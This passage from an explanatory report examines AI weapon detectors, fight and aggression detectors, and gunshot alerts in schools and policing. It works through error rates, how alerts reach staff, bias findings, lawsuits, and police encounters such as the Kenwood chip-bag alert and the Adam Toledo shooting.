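The inspector general's report, released the following month, found that the "perceived threat was based on the student's hand movement", including the position and angle of the hand, and rejected the popular account that the software had taken a chip bag for a gun. Investigators described an item that "extended slightly beyond the fingers", which Allen held at a slight angle near his hip or pocket. If 5 centimeters of the bag stuck out and the camera was 10 meters away, the visible part would have been about 5 pixels long in the example above.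 Matthews adds that the bag's reflective surface contributed, so the bag probably mattered too, though less than the headlines implied.

It is hard for outsiders to judge whether a careful person should have seen the mistake, since Omnilert declined to publish the image, citing its privacy policy. Mitchell said that the image still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Allen, who was shown the image by police, said, "In no sort of way did that look like a gun". But the three people who canceled the alert, who had a short video as well as the still image, decided within two minutes that there was no gun. This suggests that the evidence was available to anyone who looked properly.

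### Why the cancellation didn't stop the police

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Any one of them could start a police response with a phone call, so the cancellation could prevent one only if all fifteen noticed it before acting.

If each of n recipients has a probability q of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to n × q when q is small. Suppose again that the district received 2,000 alerts, canceled nearly all of them, and sent each to 15 people. Recipients would have had about 30,000 chances to make this mistake. Even if they made it only once in 30,000 notifications, the district should have expected it about once in two years.

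Notifying several people helps because any one of them may be asleep or driving, but most of the benefit comes from the first few. If each recipient has a 30% chance of missing a message in the first minute, the chance that all of them miss it is 2.7% with three recipients and practically zero with 15. Going from three to 15 removes that 2.7%, but it also means five times as many people could act on a canceled alert.

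The phone display made the mistake more likely. The alert arrived as a text message with a link to the video, which the principal paused and enlarged. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone might not notice the text canceling the alert. Zooming in also adds no detail to an object a few pixels long, and it crops out context, such as teenagers eating chips. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from police that the school grounds were clear.

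The students who later sued allege that the principal sent the school resource officer a screenshot of the alert and that the officer forwarded it to the police. A screenshot doesn't show whether the alert has since been cancelled. Trained staff had already dismissed the alert, an uncertain match in a camera image, but by the time officers arrived it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police said the officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time", which may be true, but the information was poor.

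The district says that principals receive these notifications only "for awareness purposes" and that the safety department decides whether to call the police. That rule does not seem to have been clear. The district's spokesperson, Gboyinde Onijala, first told The Banner that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, and later clarified that administrators should work with the central security staff. The spokesperson got this wrong days after the incident, so it isn't surprising that a principal got it wrong while looking at what might have been a gun.

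The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on. The inspector general could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. The report found that staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and that nobody had received individual training.

### Fewer recipients or more training

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

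Training is the weakest of these measures. It may reduce how often each person makes the mistake, but the district would still depend on every recipient to handle every alert correctly. Sending the alert only to the reviewers, and notifying everyone else once they have validated it, would be more reliable. At Kenwood this would have prevented the message about a bag of chips, and if the gun had been real, it would have delayed the principal's message by no more than two minutes.

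Charles County, also in Maryland, already works much like this. It installed Omnilert in 2023 too, but only the security team receives the alerts. "Principals are not security experts," Jason Stoddard, the district's safety director, told The Banner. When a camera catches a student with a toy gun, his team can usually send the principal a picture, identify the student and contact the parents.

Stoddard said that Charles County had not had any false positives. Some of its alerts showed toys, so he may count an alert as correct when the object looks like a gun, or as a false positive only when it leads to an unnecessary police response. Baltimore County's spokesperson said that her district is much larger, which means more alerts and more people to coordinate. A short list of alert recipients is harder to manage in a district that size, though a long list is also riskier there.

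The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert Litigation*, a page from the civil rights group that represents the students, recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers be required to check an alert's status before sending anyone. This would have helped at Kenwood even after the principal and the resource officer had missed the cancellation, if the dispatcher knew the report came from Omnilert. The group therefore also wants police to tell responding officers when a call began with an AI alert.

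### Whether the system worked as intended

Three days after the incident, Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed.

A reasonable version of this claim is that the software flagged something suspicious, people checked it, and the check worked within two minutes. A detector that never flagged a harmless object would miss many guns, so Omnilert forwards doubtful images and leaves the decision to the district.

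But the claim leaves out much of the system. Omnilert advertised human verification, and its reviewers had verified an image of a chip bag. The product also included text messages, and the inspector general found that the way they appeared on a phone could hide a cancellation. If an alert counts as a success whether the object is a gun or a chip bag, no alert can show that the system is failing. It would be more informative to measure how often police arrive and find no gun, and how often the system fails to report a real one.

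Calling the incident a communication failure has a similar problem. The police response depended on both the false alert and the principal's mistake. A system that produces thousands of alerts has to work with ordinary staff who sometimes overlook a text message.

### The finding on bias

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether racial bias had played a part. The inspector general had also received complaints that the software flagged disadvantaged students and students of color more often than others. The report concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", because the software does not use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. Davis said the next day that he still believed bias was involved. He was skeptical of the technology's use on dark-skinned people, and he doubted the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white.

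The inspector general's reasoning rules out one kind of bias, in which software uses race to classify people as dangerous, but it doesn't show that error rates are equal across races. Software that never receives information about race can still make more mistakes about dark hands in poor light, where the edge between a hand and a dark object is hard to find. A single incident can't show whether Omnilert's software does this. A finding about the software also doesn't answer Davis's question about the people who acted on the alert.

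For a better test, the district could have reviewers record the apparent skin tone of the person in each of 2,000 of its false alerts, which would give each group's share to within about two percentage points. They would need to compare those shares with each group's share of the people who appear on the same cameras at the same times of day, since some schools have more cameras or more evening activities than others.

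### The students' lawsuit

On November 17, 2026, Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. The students allege unlawful searches, negligence and false imprisonment, but have not yet proved any of these claims in court. They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

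Their complaint describes a larger police operation than Allen did in 2025. According to Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, the students allege that at least six police cars and eight officers came, and that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them. Early reports mentioned only Allen in handcuffs. The court should be able to resolve this from body-camera footage. The students also allege that one officer told them, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". If so, at least one officer recognized that the false alarm could have ended much worse if a frightened teenager had run.

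Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, quotes the complaint's charge that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because the district had a review procedure, which the students themselves say caught the error within two minutes. Their case is stronger on what happened after the alert was cancelled, and the inspector general also found weaknesses in the procedures for that stage.

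The students cite the inspector general for the claim that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% required notifying the police, which is a different measure. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a police officer's pistol would also be correct but need no response. Still, a student carrying a real gun would surely require a call to the police, so probably fewer than 1% of alerts showed one.

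The students allege that the software gave the object in Allen's hand a 90% probability of being a gun. If fewer than 1 in 100 alerts needed the police even after Omnilert's reviewers had removed the obvious mistakes, a score of 90% can hardly have meant a 90% chance of a gun, unless high-scoring alerts were far more reliable than the rest.

Omnilert said after the filing that it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of press coverage of the case, *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

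### A missed gun in Nashville

Omnilert also faces a lawsuit alleging the opposite error, a missed gun. In January 2025 a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student, and then himself. In May 2026 a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained its system. The student alleges that the software was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began. The system cost more than a million dollars, according to *Pert indított egy iskolai lövöldözés túlélője az AI-fegyverfelismerő cég ellen*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.

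The student also alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known about serious limits on what its software can detect, and failed to disclose them adequately. These limits concern camera placement, distance to the gun, angle, lighting and how much of the gun is visible. The court has not ruled on whether Omnilert disclosed enough, but the limits follow from how cameras work. A pistol hidden in a waistband doesn't appear in the image, so lowering the detection threshold wouldn't help the software find it.

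Alerts can also come too late. The Antioch shooter fired ten shots in 17 seconds, while the review that cleared Allen took one to two minutes. Even if the software had flagged the Antioch gun as soon as it appeared, a review that long would have ended well after the last shot. Cameras can help most when somebody carries a visible gun for several minutes before using it, for example while crossing a parking lot with a rifle. If a shooter draws a pistol and fires at once, a person has no time to check the alert, and even an automatic check would probably come too late to change much.

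### A clarinet and six real guns

According to news reports, a false alarm much like Kenwood's sent a Florida middle school into lockdown in December 2025, after ZeroEyes's software flagged a student holding a clarinet like a rifle and the company's reviewers let the alert through. ZeroEyes, like Omnilert, defended the alert. In both cases, the way a student held an object seems to have misled the reviewers as well as the software.

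These systems can also find real guns. Carder reports six real firearms found in one district, and Baltimore County officials showed Julian Jones, the county councilman who had asked for a review, examples in which Omnilert had "helped prevent bad outcomes". The county's statement doesn't describe those examples, so they are weak evidence, but finding six guns would be a substantial benefit.

The benefit could easily justify the false alarms if they go no further than the reviewers. Three people who each spend two minutes on each of 2,000 alerts use 200 hours of working time over two years, which is a modest amount for finding even one loaded gun. A single unnecessary encounter like the one at Kenwood could do far more harm than the loss of all those hours, and a fatal one would outweigh them many times over.

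### What a test would have to measure

The inspector general's percentages are useful because they come from a state watchdog and cover a large district over two years. But they are based only on objects that the software flagged, so they don't show how often it missed a gun that passed in front of a camera. Undark looked for independent, peer-reviewed studies of commercial AI weapons detectors and found none, so schools have very little basis for estimating the detection rate.

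A district could measure how often its cameras detect a gun on a few days when students are away. Actors would walk past the existing cameras with realistic replica guns, at three distances, in daylight and after dark, with the gun either fully visible or half covered by a hand. A hundred walks for each of the 12 combinations would measure the detection rate to within about 10 percentage points and take 20 hours in total, at one minute per walk. Repeating the test with phones, umbrellas and chip bags would show how often each sets off an alert.

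The reviewers need testing as well. A reviewer who wrongly cancels an alert about a real gun may never find out, because a canceled alert leads to no search. The district could mix images of the replica guns with images from old false alarms and send them to reviewers who don't know which is which. The results would show how often the two human checks would cancel alerts about real guns while screening out false alarms.

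## Video analytics for fights and aggression

At Kenwood, the position of a boy's hand helped make a bag of chips look like a gun. Software that looks for fights relies almost entirely on such cues from how people stand and move, because a fight need not involve any object. VOLT sells this software to American schools, but the most detailed public accounts of cameras that look for behavior come from trials in France and London. Neither trial tested fight detection, because London's planners wanted to include it but had to give up, and the French law left fights out. Police in Mannheim, Germany, are testing fight detection, but their evaluation is not due until 2027.

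### How software recognizes a fight

These systems usually start by finding the people in each frame. Some then cut out the area around each person, while others reduce each body to a stick figure, a set of points for the head, shoulders, elbows, hips and knees. Comparing frames shows how fast an arm is swinging or whether two bodies are moving toward each other. A classifier trained on clips labeled as violent or harmless turns this information into a score.

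Software seems to recognize fights much more accurately when it first finds the people in the video. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Vi-SAFE*, tested a two-step system of this kind on RWF-2000, a set of surveillance-style clips, half of which show fights. It classified 88% of the clips correctly, compared with 77% for the same kind of classifier without the first step.

A system has to discard much of the video to run with little computing power. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) describes a lightweight design that takes 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip and shrinks them to 224 by 224 pixels. In a five-second clip, those frames are about a third of a second apart, so a quick punch can start and land between two of them. After shrinking, a person who takes up a tenth of the picture's height is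 about 22 pixels tall.

### Why violence is harder to define than a gun

People watching a clear video of a scuffle can agree about every movement and still disagree about whether it was violence, whereas people looking at a clear picture of a gun will generally agree that it shows a gun. Boys wrestling for fun grab and throw each other much as boys who are fighting do. Friends who hug after a long absence close in fast and put their arms around each other, as people in a fight can, and a child playing tag runs like someone fleeing an attacker. The difference lies in what the people want and how they know each other, which their body positions may not show.

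The proxy also misses some real threats. When a robber quietly shows a knife and asks for a phone, neither the robber nor the victim moves much.

Watching for longer would resolve some of these cases, since playing children soon swap roles or start laughing. But vendors and police want the alert in the first few seconds, when play and assault look most alike.

Disagreement among people about which clips show a fight also limits what an accuracy figure can mean. If two careful viewers label the same clips and agree on 90% of them, a model that matches one viewer on 95% has probably learned some of that viewer's labeling habits as well as what a fight looks like.

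### What the benchmarks measure

High scores in this field are not new. *Intelligent Image Sensing for Crime Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier model that reached about 99% on two collections of clips, one from hockey games and one from films. Both are easier than street footage, because hockey fights take place on the same white ice and film cameras are already aimed at the fight. *FuseMamba-VD* (2025) classifies these collections as staged or sports footage and uses four harder ones, including RWF-2000 and Real-Life Violence Situations.

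The 88% on RWF-2000 is therefore a more realistic figure, but half of the dataset's clips show fights, while hardly any of a real camera's footage does. If the errors fall equally on both kinds of clip, the false alarm rate is 12%. A camera that runs continuously records 17,280 five-second clips a day, so it would raise about 2,070 false alarms a day. The true number would be lower, because much real footage is empty pavement, which is easier to judge than the harmless clips in a benchmark. Even so, limiting false alarms to one a day would require a rate of about 1 in 17,000 clips. The 88% doesn't show how many fights the software would still catch at that rate.

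A model may also do well on a benchmark because the test clips resemble the training clips. A stricter test is to train the model on one dataset and test it on another. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance* does this with 6,105 clips from three datasets, and uses the other datasets' clips only after choosing its final model. Separate datasets can still overlap, because RWF-2000 and Real-Life Violence Situations both took some of their clips from YouTube. *FuseMamba-VD* found one video that was in both the RWF-2000 training set and the Real-Life Violence Situations test set. One duplicate hardly changes a score, but clips from the same camera or the same fight would be much harder to spot.

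Footage of the worst violence is scarce, so *GTA-Crime* (2025) uses a video game to generate shootings and stabbings seen from a security camera's viewpoint. Models trained on the game footage then need an extra step to adapt them to real footage.

The official evaluation of the French trials, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), provides the best evidence of how detection software performs on unfamiliar cameras. It covers events other than fights, but the problems it found would affect fight detection too. Results on working cameras differed from those in the laboratory tests before the contract. The same algorithm raised fewer false alarms when the camera was closer. Technicians had adjusted the system in fine weather before the 2024 Olympics, and had to switch some cameras off temporarily during heavy rain. A knock that shifts a camera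 can also cause many false alarms and misses, because the software then analyses the wrong area.

### Microphones that detect "aggression"

Audio aggression detectors had the same problem earlier, and reporters tested it directly. In 2019 the American news organization ProPublica bought a microphone with software from the Dutch company Sound Intelligence that is supposed to detect aggressive voices. According to the copy of ProPublica's story in the AI Incident Database, hundreds of schools, hospitals, banks, stores and prisons used the software, including more than 100 in the United States.

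Kao and Gillum explain in *Methodology* that the software scores the sound between 0 and 1 dozens of times a second and raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for long enough. The score doesn't depend on loudness, because that varies with how far away the speaker is. It tends to rise when a voice is high and rough, so vocal strain is the proxy for aggression.

The reporters recorded 40 students at two high schools. During about two hours of games such as Pictionary, in which nobody was aggressive or pretended to be, the detector triggered 565 times, or about once every 13 seconds. Most of the triggers were shouts, many from students calling out answers, but 43 were laughter and 42 were cheering.

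In a second test, pairs of students acted out frightening or angry scenes, and listeners judged which screams and shouts sounded aggressive. The detector responded to 30 of the 65 aggressive ones (46%) and 17 of the 50 others (34%), so an alert multiplied the odds that a scream or shout was aggressive by only about 1.4. With samples this small, even that difference could be due to chance. The detector also responded to 16 of 54 bursts of laughter and 4 of 11 coughs.

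Every student whose ordinary speech set off the detector in the pair test was a girl, and two girls set it off regularly. This can happen without any data on speakers' sex, because the software responds to pitch and women's voices are higher. But it often didn't respond to very high shrieks. Sound Intelligence suggested that shrieks might resemble the crying babies in its training data, which the company had labeled as not aggressive.

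The company acknowledged that the detector is imperfect but called it a valuable early warning system, particularly when customers calibrate it properly and test it on site. Acted screams may differ from real ones, so the 46% may make the product look worse than it is, but this objection doesn't apply to the laughter and coughs, which were real. Kao and Gillum also note that quiet anger didn't trigger the detector.

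### Raised arms at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, tried video analytics at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. It connected software to the station's analog cameras, which were about 20 years old, and chose 11 groups of events to look for, from people on the track to litter. One group included acts of aggression.

*Smart Stations*, TfL's report on the trial, explains that TfL had to abandon detecting aggression before it started, partly because of the training data the model would have needed. TfL set the software to detect raised arms instead, as "common behaviour linked to acts of aggression". But people also raise their arms to wave, stretch or pull on a coat, and someone can throw a punch without first raising their arms.

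The software raised 66 alerts for raised arms, including those set off by staff testing it. The report doesn't state how many were correct. Staff reported no workplace violence at the station during the trial, so the trial couldn't show whether raised arms accompany attacks on staff. TfL also found that an employee who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise both arms to call for help. That could work well, because staff would have agreed on what the gesture means.

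The station's supervisors received the alerts on a desktop computer or an iPad. They could look at the image, mark the alert as valid or invalid, and go to the scene or call for support. Using the system was voluntary. Supervisors received over 19,000 alerts of all kinds, about 55 a day, and acknowledged a little over 60% of them. They acknowledged some only hours or days later, which would be too late to intervene in an assault.

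Supervisors also had some triggers switched off. The software couldn't distinguish an e-scooter from a child's scooter, which caused many false alerts. It was very accurate at finding litter, but staff didn't want an alert for every newspaper and paper cup.

### The French trials

A French law of May 19, 2023, allowed the police and transport operators to run video analytics software on cameras at large sports and cultural events, in preparation for the Paris Olympics. The evaluation covers eight types of situation: entering a forbidden zone, moving in the wrong direction, dense crowds, sudden crowd movements, abandoned objects, firearms, fires and people on the ground after a fall. Sudden crowd movements and people on the ground come closest to signs of violence.

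Video operators received the alerts, checked the image and could then notify a command post or have someone sent to the scene. Their check was important because the law treats the software as an aid to decisions. The alert named the type of event but didn't mark it in the picture. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, would have liked it to be marked. SNCF, the national railway, preferred its staff to judge the image without being influenced by the software. SNCF has a good point, since a box around a suitcase influences what the reviewer sees, but without a box it takes longer to find the event in a crowded picture.

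The table gives the results that the operators reported.

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| Entering a forbidden zone | SNCF, 56 days at six events | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| Dense crowd | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Dense crowd | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% |
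| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, 56 days at six events | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The software did best at detecting events defined almost entirely by position, such as a person crossing a line, though perspective can make someone on a platform appear to stand on the track. It did worse when the event depended on how an object related to a person. A suitcase counts as abandoned only if its owner has left, and the software couldn't tell the owner from any other passerby. It also mistook benches, puddles and homeless people sitting still for luggage. Violence is closer to the abandoned suitcase because it also depends on a relationship that the camera doesn't show.

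The two events closest to violence, people on the ground and crowd movements, produced almost no usable evidence. The Paris police never used the detection of people on the ground in operation because the software confused them with any object of similar size. In Cannes, it once mistook the sidewalk for a person. Operators often set the threshold for crowd movements so high that alerts were very rare, and RATP got none during the Olympics. At SNCF, the software flagged a group of people who were simply walking the same way.

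Correct alerts were often useless too. Of RATP's 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, 1,569 (75%) were technically correct, but RATP considered only 14 (0.7%) operationally relevant. The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical false positives, where the software is wrong, from operational ones, where it correctly detects something nobody needs to know about, such as a maintenance worker on the tracks. A fight detector that flagged a boxing lesson would similarly produce an operational false positive.

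The extreme case was the 2024 Cannes film festival, where the city's system raised 37,194 alarms. Staff reviewed 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone. Later tests went better after the city chose cameras mounted lower and raised the alarm threshold. In those tests, officers went out once, to check a weapon detected at the Christmas market's funfair, and found an unsharpened katana that somebody had won at a stall.

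The number of incidents the software misses is still largely unknown. To count them, people have to watch the same footage and note what it missed. The committee repeatedly asked for this on a sample of footage, but only some operators did it, and only occasionally.

### The case for directing attention

Users' strongest argument for the software is that nobody is watching most cameras. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators. If 50 operators were on duty at once, each would be responsible for 1,400 cameras. SNCF's software produced 1,552 alerts over 56 days, or about 28 a day. That many alerts can be useful even if two-thirds are false, because an operator can reject a false one at a glance.

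The trials offer some support for this. RATP halved its response time after an alert. The committee saw a real benefit at Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site with a large uninhabited island that had no permanent patrol. The software led to an intervention there, the only one it produced for the Paris police. SNCF counted four interventions during the two Games. The committee observes that these numbers are very low for the money and equipment involved. However, a benefit was unusually hard to show at the Games because police and volunteers were nearly everywhere. The committee called the software's operational value "limited but real".

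The French Senate concluded in 2025 that the results were too limited to justify either keeping or dropping the system. It noted that all the users had welcomed the technology. Their approval deserves some weight because they dealt with the false alerts, but like schools with weapon scanners, they rarely learn what the software missed.

Parliament has nevertheless extended the trials twice. The first trial ended on March 31, 2025. According to a summary in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, a law of March 20, 2026, extended the trial to December 31, 2027. A broader security law, which the Constitutional Council upheld almost entirely in the summer of 2026, moves the end to 2030. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that opposes the technology, explains that the law also allows the software around buildings at particular risk of terrorism or serious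 violence, for three months at a time with unlimited renewals. The group asks whether the evaluation committee will continue. Longer use in ordinary places could provide the evidence that the Games couldn't, provided someone collects it.

### Mannheim, Hamburg and Berlin

To find fights, the Mannheim police use software that searches for movements such as hitting and kicking and alerts their command center in real time, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Evaluation of video surveillance in Mannheim not until 2027*. Officers there assess the alert on live video and can send a patrol. Police in Hamburg tried similar software in 2023 at Hansaplatz, a square near the main railway station.

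The Mannheim police make many of their own training clips. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Damit die KI lernt* describes officers fighting each other from a script. By August 2026 they had made 2,000 films and planned to reach 10,000, according to *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* (2026), a critical commentary on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org. If the officers perform in front of the cameras that the software will use, staging avoids the benchmarks' problem of training on footage from other cameras. But colleagues pull their punches and know when the scene begins, so a classifier can learn to recognize police officers acting out a fight and do much worse on two drunk strangers who grab each other's jackets.

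No independent figures show how many real fights the Mannheim software catches or how many of its alerts are false. Schwarzbeck (2025) visited after seven years of testing and reported in *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen* that the technology worked badly. The August 2026 commentary objected that there was still no evidence of what the software achieves. The state's interior ministry considers video surveillance a useful part of keeping high-crime places safe, which may be true of the cameras even if the software adds nothing.

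The evaluation could begin with assaults that took place in view of a camera and that the police learned about without the software's help. If there were 40 of them and the software had flagged 30, its detection rate would probably be between 60% and 86%. That range is wide, but it would be a far better basis for a decision than results from scripted films. The state's governing coalition didn't wait for such an evaluation. In May 2026 it agreed to combine behavior recognition with face recognition in Mannheim and two other cities, as *Kameras sollen prüfen, wer und wie brav du bist* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) reports.

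Berlin began using video analytics in late October 2026, with 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square where many homeless people spend their days. The software analyzes people as stick figures, according to *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (Schwarzbeck, 2026). Stick figures help protect privacy by hiding faces, but they also remove facial expressions and may leave out objects people are holding. An officer in the video control room therefore has to supply the context.

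The software looks for people lying on the ground as well as for blows. This is sensible because a person on the ground may have been stabbed, but at Kottbusser Tor the software will mostly detect people who have nowhere else to sleep. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*, describes a man who sleeps on a mattress at the square and notes that the system has to register him whenever he lies down.

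## What officers do when an alert sends them

Officers watching Kottbusser Tor can look at live video before they send a patrol. A gunshot alert gives a place, a time and a number of rounds, but no picture. "ShotSpotter identifies gunfire, not individuals," SoundThinking (2026) wrote in a statement about a lawsuit.

Officers therefore arrive knowing that somebody nearby may have a gun, but not whom to look for. Chicago's police rules gave alerts the same priority as gun crimes in progress and warned officers that "an offender or multiple offenders may be on scene". The warning is sensible, but it applies equally to everyone the officers meet.

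A four-minute delay makes the search much harder. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 130 meters in 90 seconds and 460 meters in five and a half minutes. The area the shooter could have reached is then 13 times as large, and it probably contains many more people who had nothing to do with the shooting.

### Chicago's stop records

Few alerts in Chicago led to a recorded stop. The Chicago Office of Inspector General matched the 50,176 alerts from January 2020 through May 2021 to the reports that officers must file when they stop someone. Of these, 1,056 alerts (2.1%) shared an event number with at least one report. Officers stopped 1,740 people after those alerts, and as many as seven after a single alert.

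| What officers did or found | Alerts | Share of the 1,056 alerts with a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Patted down at least one person | 825 | 78% |
| Searched at least one person or vehicle | 342 | 32% |
| Arrested at least one person | 244 | 23% |
| Recovered at least one gun | 152 | 14% |

Officers patted people down after at least 673 alerts without finding a gun. But they found at least 152 guns in 1,740 stops, or about 9%, which is high for street stops. A federal judge found in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013) that only 1.5% of New York's frisks had turned up any weapon. Some of the difference may come from record-keeping, because an officer who finds a gun has more reason to enter the right event number.

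The 2.1% is too low if officers filed reports under other event numbers. The inspector general searched the remaining reports and found 1,366 that mentioned ShotSpotter, under 917 event numbers. Even if each of those numbers belonged to a different alert, recorded stops would have followed only 3.9% of alerts. That figure excludes any stops that officers didn't record.

### How an alert becomes a reason to suspect a neighborhood

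Many of the 1,366 reports mentioned how many alerts the area usually had and didn't concern a particular alert. The inspector general read a sample of 72, and in 10 of them officers gave the frequency of alerts as part of their reason for stopping someone or for what they did during the stop. In 13 others, officers were responding to a specific alert and had filed the report under another number. If the sample is representative, officers cited alert frequency in roughly 100 to 320 of the 1,366 stops.

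In one of these cases, officers were patrolling an area "known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications" when they saw a car parked more than 12 inches from the curb. They shone a spotlight at it, and the passenger adjusted his waistband and bent forward. An officer patted him down, citing the "known violent area", his movements and his trembling hands, and found no weapon. In another, a man gave officers the middle finger. They noticed something heavy in his hoodie pocket and thought it might be a gun, partly because of the many alerts nearby, but it wasn't one. Only one of the 10 stops led to an arrest, of a man who ran from officers and threw a loaded pistol onto a roof.

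American law makes this use of alerts easy. The Supreme Court has held that being in a high-crime area does not justify a stop by itself but can count as one reason among several. The number of alerts looks like an objective measure of crime, so an officer can cite it instead of explaining from experience why a street is dangerous.

But the count depends on where the city put sensors, and only 12 police districts had them. It also includes alerts that police never confirmed. The two districts with the most alerts each averaged 11 to 12 a day, so nearly everyone there spent most of their time in an area with frequent alerts. Being in such an area may slightly raise the chance that any given passerby has a gun, but it can't help an officer tell one passerby from another. A count of confirmed shootings on the block in the past month would be a better measure.

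Research by Piza and colleagues is evidence against the idea that alerts make officers more aggressive. Alerts brought no more police enforcement than 911 calls did, according to a summary from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. The alerts were also no more reliable than the calls. Police in Kansas City were 15% more likely to classify an alert as unfounded.

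This finding is reassuring about what officers do after an alert, but less so about the total number of stops. A gunshot detector sends police to many places that nobody called about. In St. Louis, police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% after the sensors were installed, according to a 2020 study by Mares and Blackburn that the inspector general cites. If each response is as likely to lead to a stop as before, the number of stops from those responses also rises by 80%. A comparison of alerts with calls would also miss stops like the one over the badly parked car, because no alert sent the officers there.

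### The killing of Adam Toledo

At about 2:36 a.m. on March 29, 2021, an alert sent Chicago officers Eric Stillman and Corina Gallegos toward a street corner a few blocks away. The *Summary Report of Investigation* (2021) by the Civilian Office of Police Accountability, the city agency that investigates police shootings, describes what happened next.

Just over a minute after the alert, Stillman saw two people in an alley less than a block from the reported location. They were Adam Toledo, who was 13, and a 21-year-old man. The officers saw nobody else on the street. They drove into the alley in an unmarked car with its headlights off, and the two ran. Gallegos detained the man while Stillman chased Toledo alone. Toledo stopped at a gap in a fence with a pistol in his right hand. He tossed it behind the fence and turned around, raising his hands, and Stillman shot him once in the chest.

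The alert was correct. A neighbor had heard seven shots, and police found seven shell casings nearby, which the agency links to the pistol by the fence. The residue on Toledo could have come from firing a gun or from being near one, so it doesn't establish who fired. Prosecutors charged the 21-year-old with reckless discharge of a firearm.

The agency concluded that the shooting violated department policy, because Toledo was obeying the order to show his hands, and recommended that the department dismiss Stillman. The county's top prosecutor declined to file charges, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Adam Toledo shooting*. The agency didn't fault the officers for trying to stop the pair. It rejected several of their reasons, such as the claim that this was a "high gang area", but accepted the short delay, the short distance and the empty street as reasons for the stop.

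Mayor Brandon Johnson has blamed ShotSpotter for Toledo's death, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. The alert brought two officers, who expected to find someone with a gun, to the alley within about 90 seconds. At least two people also called 911 about gunfire, so police might have come anyway, but perhaps too late to find anyone.

Stillman chased an armed suspect alone and ran past garbage cans he could have used as cover, and the alert did not make him do either. The agency notes that other officers arrived within two minutes of the shot, so he could have waited for them. Only a different response could have saved Toledo, because a more accurate detector would still have sent the same officers to the same alley.

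### Fireworks on Winchester Avenue

In January 2024, three Chicago officers responded to an alert on the South Side at about 11:30 p.m. and saw a boy standing near a house. As one officer got out of the car, a loud bang went off, and the officer fired toward the boy but missed. The bang came from fireworks, according to preliminary findings in the Civilian Office of Police Accountability's *COPA Releases Video & Other Material From Officer-Involved Shooting* (2024). Nobody had fired at the officers, and police found no weapon. Video shows the boy lighting fireworks as police approached, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024).

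The agency doesn't state what set off the alert. It may have been gunfire elsewhere on the block or the boy's earlier fireworks. If it was the fireworks, the officer and the detector both mistook the same kind of sound for gunfire. The bang would have seemed to confirm the alert, but it should have added almost no evidence of a shooting, because the boy's fireworks would have caused both.

The alert probably mattered more here than in the Toledo case. After reading a report of gunfire, an officer who hears a bang will think of a gun, when on an ordinary patrol the first thought may well be fireworks. But the alert did not identify the boy as a suspect, and it was the officer who decided to shoot at him before seeing a weapon.

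### What courts allow

American police may briefly stop someone if they have reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest the person is involved in a crime. This takes less evidence than an arrest does. After a gunshot alert, the probability that the person in front of the officer fired a gun is the product of two others:

probability = (chance that the alert was real gunfire) × (chance that this person fired, if it was)

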